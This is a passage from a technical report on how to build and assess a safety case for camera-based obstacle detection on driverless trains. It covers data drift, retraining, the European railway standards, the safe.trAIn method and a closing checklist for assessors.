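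Fog can also cause many trains to request help at once. If 30 trains stop, three operators are on duty and each case takes five minutes, the last train waits 45 minutes for an operator. The railway can reduce this wait by letting trains continue slowly without human approval, but only if tests have shown that the detectors work at the reduced range.

### Slow drift and retraining

Gradual changes may never trigger an alarm. If the average feature similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 over a year, nearly every image still passes a threshold of 0.90. To detect such a change, the operator has to compare averages over weeks or months instead of checking single images.

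A lasting drop in detection distance is fairly easy to notice on a railway because trains pass the same objects every day. The system can record how far away it first detects a certain signal post. If this distance varies by about 30 m from one pass to the next, the average of 40 independent passes is uncertain by only about 5 m, so a lasting drop from 620 to 600 m would soon show. The passes should all be from similar light and weather, or the onset of winter could be mistaken for a failing camera. If the distance falls for only one train, the probable cause is its camera or the pane in front of it. A drop across the whole fleet suggests a change on the line or a software fault.

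When a familiar signal gets a new meaning, the infrastructure manager has to announce the change, and the operator needs a rule that any such change triggers a review of the software.

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes a development cycle from the safe.trAIn project, in which trains discover new conditions in service and collect data for further training. The project did not show that its drift monitoring works. Keeping only the images that a monitor flags would bias the new training data, because it would leave out detection failures that raised no alarm. The operator should add a random sample of ordinary images and scenes in which LiDAR or radar found an object that the camera missed.

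One reason to repeat all the tests after retraining is that a network can lose earlier abilities while learning new classes, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting* that Ferreira and colleagues mention. If the new training data include snow, the monitor also needs a new average and threshold, or it will keep flagging snow that the detector can now handle. Before the new version controls the brakes, it can run alongside the old one on trains in service so that engineers can examine every scene where their outputs differ.

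## What the safety case must show before approval

An operator needs approval from outside its engineering team to put a driverless train into service or let a retrained detector control the brakes. To get it, the operator must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. European rules detail how to make this argument for conventional electronics and software but include very little guidance for models trained on images.

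### The European approval route

Four rules matter most for obstacle detection on a new driverless train.

| Rule | Main duties | Gap for learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety method, EU Regulation 402/2013 | Identify the hazards of a significant change, show that each risk is acceptable, have an independent body assess the work | No recognised code of practice for learned perception |
| EN 50126 | Manage reliability, availability, maintainability and safety through 12 life-cycle stages, from concept to decommissioning | No stage for collecting training data or training a model |
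| EN 50129 | Write a safety case for safety-related electronics, including its conditions of use | No list of suitable evidence for a trained network |
| EN 50716 | Develop, test and assess software according to its safety integrity level | Describes the problems of machine learning without solving them |

For the branch line, the safety case starts with a hazard, such as hitting a person on a level crossing because the system failed to detect them. The operator has to show that this risk is acceptable. Because there is no code of practice to follow and metros are too sheltered to be a useful comparison, the operator has to calculate the risk or compare the system with human drivers. An independent assessment body examines the safety case and reports on it, and the national safety authority or the EU Agency for Railways then decides whether to authorise the train.

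Conditions of use under EN 50129 can help manage distribution shift. For example, if the tests support detection at 100 km/h in clear air but not in mist, the safety case can include a lower speed in mist as a condition that every operator of the train must follow.

### Why the software standard discourages machine learning

EN 50716 (2023), from the series *Railway applications*, grades software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) and lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer may still use such a technique after writing down the reasons in the quality assurance plan, but the assessor may reject the choice. If the developer uses one of the approved combinations of techniques, the assessor must accept it and checks only that the developer applied it correctly. The developer has to justify any other combination.

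Annex C.3 of EN 50716 explains the poor grade with four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving:

- The training data may lack situations that occur in practice.
- Testers cannot see how the trained network works, so they do not know how much of it their tests cover.
- Nobody can easily check that the network has learned the intended function.
- A small change in an image can completely change the answer, because the network learns correlations instead of causes.

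The first problem is distribution shift, although the annex does not use the term. It calls for training data broad enough that an unrepresented situation is "sufficiently unlikely", but gives no probability and no method for estimating one.

The second problem undermines code coverage, a standard check on how much of a program's code the tests run. If a conventional program contains the rule "if visibility is below 1,000 m, slow down", a tester has to run it once above the limit and once below to test all the code. A neural network has hardly any such branches. It performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty track at noon can run almost all of its code. Thomas and Conrad therefore consider code coverage ineffective for learned models, and they know of no accepted replacement.

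Thomas and Conrad also describe a gap between the requirement "detect people" and the millions of numbers inside a network, none of which an engineer can trace back to a requirement. Their micro-ODDs would partly fill this gap with intermediate requirements, such as detecting a person at 610 m on an unlit, wet night. A developer can check each one against the training data and the test results. They expect this to give a single network only a low level of integrity, so redundant channels and monitors would have to provide the rest.

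### New standards, the AI Act and rules outside the EU

A planned amendment to EN 50716 will not provide the missing method. The April 2026 draft, also titled *Railway applications*, rewrites Annex C.3 and adds guidance on AI tools for software development, but no new technical requirements. CENELEC (2026), the European standards body for electrical engineering, plans to steer developers towards uses of AI that are not critical to safety. The catalogue entry for *Railway applications* forecasts publication in April 2027.

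In Germany, safe.trAIn led to two DIN specifications. One covers the ODD, and Weiß and colleagues describe the other, DIN DKE SPEC 99002, as a set of basic terms for AI in railways. Shared terms prevent misunderstandings between a supplier and an assessor, but they do not define what evidence is sufficient. The car industry is further ahead with ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which describes how to build a safety argument for AI in four phases. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) points out that even this document does not specify the safety requirements the AI has to meet.

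The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), required high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness. The final Act of 2024 puts products under the rail interoperability directive on a separate list, and most duties for high-risk AI do not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for railways. A train builder therefore cannot tell from the Act's own deadlines for high-risk systems when its duties will change.

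Britain relies more on goals than on prescribed methods. The Office of Rail and Road's guidance sets a goal for detection range and leaves the operator to show how the train meets it. The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products generally, lists the topics that a safety case must cover but does not prescribe techniques. Both approaches avoid the low rating that EN 50716 gives machine learning, but neither specifies how many encounters in fog are enough.

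### How safe.trAIn built its safety argument

The safe.trAIn project tried to fill this gap for a driverless regional train. Its starting point was a list of *AI safety concerns*, which are problems specific to AI that may make a system less safe. The method has four steps:

1. Experts in AI, safety and railways choose the concerns that apply to the system.
2. They break each concern down into goals that fit the train and its surroundings.
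3. For each goal, they write *verifiable requirements*, which are statements that a test or review can show to be true or false.
4. Developers measure the system against these requirements and correct it until all of them are true.

Inaccurate labels are one example. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track, the network learns from contradictory labels. Schnitzer and colleagues set three goals for this concern: a sound labelling process, a known effect of label errors, and automatic detection of doubtful labels. To meet the first goal, annotators must pass a test on the labelling guideline. To meet the second, developers train the same network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately damaged ones, and the difference in score must stay below a limit chosen in advance.

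Some requirements have no score. For example, one could be that a certain number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for choosing the neural network.

The next table lists all 22 concerns with the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

| Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inadequate ODD | Documented process for defining and maintaining the ODD |
| Inadequate performance requirements, insufficient documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor model design | Reviews and documents |
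| Biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficiently representative data, bad division of the data | Measures of data quality, some of which experts have to interpret |
| Overfitting or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, explanations of outputs, robustness tests |
| Integration problems | Established practice for safety-critical software |
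| Hardware problems, problems with operational data | Tests on the target computer, field tests |
| Too little transparency for those affected | Records for the whole life cycle, a user manual that explains the model's decisions |
| Problems with synthetic data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | Not demonstrated |
| Concept drift | Set aside as irrelevant |

Zeller and Schnitzer name evidence for 17 of the 22 concerns. That count is a poor measure of progress, because the four concerns in the "not demonstrated" row are all about how the detector behaves when real conditions differ from its training data. Even complete documentation cannot replace missing evidence of how the detector behaves in conditions such as snow at twilight.

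The list may also be incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend adding any new concerns found on a particular railway, and they treat some concerns as more important than others.

### Gathering evidence during development

The safe.trAIn project proposes building the safety case throughout development, with every test adding evidence, whereas engineers on conventional projects often write much of it near the end. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, developers first test the model on its own with stored images. They then test it together with the other software, first in a simulation and afterwards on the real computer with real sensors.

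Field tests follow in two stages. In *shadow mode*, the system processes live images but cannot operate the brakes. If those tests succeed, it controls the train in planned test scenarios on a real track. An independent assessor examines the evidence before regular service begins.

Shadow mode is a safe way to record difficult conditions on the actual line. But like any trial in daily service, it provides little evidence about how often the system fails to detect people, so the planned scenarios have to include staged obstacles in more than one kind of weather.

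Retraining makes approval harder. Railways traditionally update safety-critical software every few months or years, partly because each reassessment takes a long time, but a learned detector may need an update after its first winter. Software can repeat thousands of image tests overnight and add the results to the safety case, but it cannot replace expert reviews or run new field tests in fog. Developers can therefore produce new versions much faster than anyone can assess them. The operator and assessor should agree in advance which changes require a full reassessment, and these should normally include changes to the network's weights.

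### Tracing one weather claim down to its threshold

Schnitzer and colleagues apply the method to safe.trAIn's track detector, a network that classifies each pixel as track or not. Their general concern is a lack of robustness, which they first divide into vulnerability to deliberate attacks, such as an image pattern designed to fool the network, and vulnerability to natural changes. The project team judged such attacks too unlikely to matter in its risk analysis, so only natural changes need tests.

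The ODD provides the list of natural changes: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. The goal is that the detector copes well enough with each. For every condition i, the developers prepare a set of test images D_i and apply the requirement

PI(D_i) ≥ v_i

PI is a performance indicator, here the mean IoU between the predicted and true track, and v_i is the lowest acceptable score. Experts set v_i before the test, taking into account how likely the condition is and how severe the consequences would be. Schnitzer and colleagues give no values.

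Suppose the experts set the minimum score for fog at 0.80 and the detector scores 0.85. The detector meets the requirement, and a reviewer can follow the argument from the general concern to a single number. This is better than a supplier's statement that its system "works in all weather", and the detector's performance in fog is scored separately from its performance in sunshine.

But a detector with a high IoU may still not see far enough for the train to stop in time. On straight, level track, the number of track pixels beyond a given distance falls with the square of that distance. If the camera sees the track from 30 m onwards, the part beyond 300 m accounts for only (30/300)² = 1% of the track's pixels. Fog could hide all of that part and lower the IoU by only about 0.01. The detector would still pass with 0.84, although the fog would hide more than half of the distance that a train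 at 100 km/h needs to stop.

A requirement based on the task would be easier to justify to an assessor than 0.80. To decide whether a person 600 m away is on the track or beside it, the system might need to locate the track to within half a metre, which is about four pixels with the long lens assumed earlier. The safety case could then be required to show that the predicted track at 600 m is off by at most four pixels in a stated share of runs, at a visibility near the ODD's limit.

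Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear how a component's score affects the whole train, and that a fixed threshold can create false confidence. They ask the experts to discuss and document whether the evidence is adequate. Thomas and Conrad go further and want developers to state how uncertain each argument in the safety case is. For a score of 0.81 from three foggy mornings, developers would then record the small number of mornings instead of just "true".

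Real recordings of every condition are scarce, so developers make the test sets by altering ordinary images, for instance by changing brightness and contrast. The robustness result therefore depends on evidence that the altered images represent real weather, which safe.trAIn could not provide. Robustness should not count as fully demonstrated either, at least for weather that developers tested only on altered images.

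The safety case must also address conditions that nobody listed. Developers search for other changes that weaken the detector, collect examples and set a threshold for those too. This *counterfactual analysis* can reveal unexpected weaknesses, but finding none may only mean that the search was too narrow.

### What the project could not demonstrate

Schnitzer and colleagues propose two requirements for closing the synthetic-to-real gap. The detector's scores on real and synthetic images must differ by less than a chosen limit, and the network's artificial neurons must produce similar outputs for both kinds of image.

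The second requirement is a sensible addition because scores can match by coincidence. Road detectors scored much the same on real night images as on images from a generator that had learned what night looks like from wildlife cameras. Similar activity would make such a coincidence less likely, but it would not prove that a distant person looks right, because most of the activity comes from the rest of the image. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of a gap between generated and real images, and their own project did not demonstrate it either.

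**Corner cases** are rare situations in which a model may fail, such as a child lying between the rails in snow at dusk. Showing that the model is reliable would require a way of finding the corner cases in the ODD, good results on them, and a monitor that reliably recognises scenes unlike the training data during service. The published monitors are not good enough because they classify too many scenes with light fog as normal.

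The project did not address uncertainty. Zeller and Schnitzer distinguish three kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data itself, for example when fog has removed nearly all of a person's contrast. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data can reduce it. *Domain* uncertainty is about whether the model is operating in the setting it was built for. The distinction helps developers choose between retraining a detector and adding a sensor.

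For **data drift**, the train needs a monitor that automatically detects, in real time, a significant loss of performance or a change in operating conditions. Methods for this exist, but the project did not apply them to its train. This gap looks like the easiest of the four to narrow, since trains can compare their detection distance for the same signal posts every day. That comparison would not reveal every change, because a detector may get worse at finding people while still finding posts.

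Weiß and colleagues judge the project more favourably. They conclude that safe.trAIn demonstrated how to develop and validate trustworthy AI functions for railways, and report that the participating TÜV companies, German organisations for technical inspection, prepared a conceptual assessment. This is compatible with the gaps that Zeller and Schnitzer report. The project showed how a safety argument could fit together, but approving a particular train would also require the missing evidence.

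### Concept drift and new kinds of object

Zeller and Schnitzer set concept drift aside on the grounds that the obstacles a train must detect will not change significantly. They argue that a human will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This is clearly right for the human body, and the system should classify a person standing on the rails the same way in 2050 as it does today.

The argument is weaker for everything else on the track. Trains often stay in service for 30 years or more. Shared electric scooters appeared within ten years of a train entering service in 2010, and a train delivered today may encounter delivery robots at level crossings. In this report's terms, a new kind of object is a semantic shift, not concept drift, so Zeller and Schnitzer can be right to exclude concept drift while the danger remains. The safety case must then cover new objects through evidence on corner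 cases and data drift, and the project could not provide that evidence.

True concept drift can also occur when the rules change. Suppose a railway introduces small inspection robots that run between the rails and move aside when a train approaches. Braking was the correct response to a small machine on the track before the robots were introduced, but the same image now requires a different response. Such cases are probably rarer in obstacle detection than in software that reads signals, but the safety case should still cover them.

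The project's earlier plan was more cautious. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* lists discovering concept drift among the tasks during operation. Keeping this task need not take much work. Once a year, the operator could review new vehicles, new equipment and changed rules, and test the detector on anything new that could reach the track.

### The case for certifying some trains now

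A more optimistic argument from 2022 is that existing standards are almost sufficient for driverless freight and metro trains in open surroundings. The established European standards would cover all conventional parts of the train, and UL 4600 would cover the parts that use machine learning.

The argument depends on a cautious design:

- Learned models only interpret sensor data. Conventional software decides when to brake.
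- The existing signalling system still keeps trains apart, so the detector only has to look for people, vehicles and other unexpected objects.
- Each safety-critical perception module has two channels that work in different ways. If only one reports danger, the train assumes that there is danger.
- The train travels at no more than 120 km/h, because experimental evidence on obstacle detection ends there.

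Gleirscher and colleagues' six-channel design follows the same pattern. Under UL 4600, engineers list hazards that arise because there is no driver, such as an undetected obstacle or a misread signal. They describe how operating conditions affect each hazard, then examine every step from the sensor to the brake.

The strongest argument for this design is that it keeps the unsolved problem small. Engineers can specify and check the braking logic completely, regardless of what happens inside the neural network. If the detector reports an obstacle at 500 m, the train's reaction is predictable, so an assessor can concentrate on whether the report is correct.

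The argument is a thought experiment without risk figures. It assumes that channels fail independently, but fog and darkness can make them fail together. It also treats the ODD as complete because the signalling system sends trains only over approved track. That restriction doesn't account for weather, since a train can meet fog on an approved line.

The argument also leaves out an experienced driver's ability to notice an unusual noise or smell from the train itself, and it is unclear how to specify or test a system that would do the same. The restriction to freight and metro trains is based on speed. By that reasoning, the branch line's passenger trains might qualify at 100 km/h, although an accident with passengers aboard would have worse consequences than one on a freight train.

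UL 4600 gives an applicant a better structure for the safety argument than EN 50716 does, but it doesn't reduce the evidence on distribution shift that the applicant needs.

### Tonk's levels and the SACRED method

According to Thomas and Conrad's summary, Tonk and colleagues (2023) organise safety work into three levels: the whole train, its learned systems such as perception, and the individual learned software component. These levels help sort the evidence on distribution shift. A test of one network in fog provides evidence about a component. Whether the camera and radar fail together concerns the perception system, and whether the train slows down in time concerns the whole train. A supplier with only component-level evidence has not shown that the train is safe.

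SACRED is a method for an earlier stage, when the train exists only as an idea. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, developed it with a proposed GoA4 light-rail system in Berlin in mind. It has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea into a description of the operating conditions and a specific scenario.
2. Identify hazards, both in the physical world and in the computer's representation of it.
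3. Check them with train drivers or against incident reports, and work out the best responses.
4. Rank the hazards, and return to step 2 if new ones have appeared.
5. Plan what happens when the system misses a hazard or reacts wrongly.
6. Compare the design with available technology.
7. Define the limits within which the train can operate safely.

The division in step 2 is helpful for perception because it separates physical hazards, such as a person on the rails, from digital ones, such as that person missing from the software's list of obstacles. A driver who has never worked with such software is unlikely to think of the digital hazard.

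Hunter and colleagues also criticise average performance figures, because these can hide rare situations where a system consistently performs badly. Their method could help a railway discover such situations before it buys any cameras. It cannot yet help an assessor decide on approval, because they leave the details of each step to later work and their only example is a hypothetical train. safe.trAIn's method is much closer to being usable for approval because it produces testable requirements.

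None of these methods guarantees that a safety case is complete. Zeller and Schnitzer point to a safety case for a car's pedestrian detector that became huge even though the ODD was very restricted, and it was still unclear whether its argument was complete. An assessor should therefore judge a safety case by its weakest important claim rather than its length.

### A checklist for the assessor

The assessor should ask for the original test records as well as the summary, because many of the warning signs below are visible only in the records. If evidence is missing, the assessor can accept a condition of use, such as the lower speed in mist, instead of refusing approval, provided tests support that condition.

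| Subject | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Measurable limits for every factor, a reason for every excluded combination, a version number | Labels such as "bad weather" |
| Recordings | Number of separate runs, dates and places for each condition | Only the number of frames or annotations |
| Independence of the test | A list of all training data, including pretraining, and a test route that the developers have never used | Frames from one video in both training and test data |
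| Detection | Encounters, misses and the upper limit on the miss rate for each condition, at the required distance | A single average score |
| Combined conditions | Real tests of linked factors, such as darkness with rain and wet rails | An estimate from separate tests |
| Altered or simulated images | Comparison with real recordings from the same camera, including which people the detector missed | Equal average scores as the only proof |
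| Thresholds | The date of each decision, its link to stopping the train, results for every version tested | Limits that changed after the test |
| Monitoring | Share of the detector's misses that raise an alarm, false alarms per hour, delay | Only the share of unusual images recognised |
| Redundant sensors | Joint misses in fog and darkness and with dirty or icy covers | Separate miss rates multiplied together |
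| Leaving the ODD | Video tests of the whole response, from the first change in conditions to a safe speed or standstill | Tests on single images |
| Changes in service | Trends in detection distance, a yearly review of new objects and rules, a named person in charge | The claim that obstacles do not change |
| Retraining | Results for the old and new versions in every condition, and a rule for when reassessment is necessary | Tests only on the newly added data |
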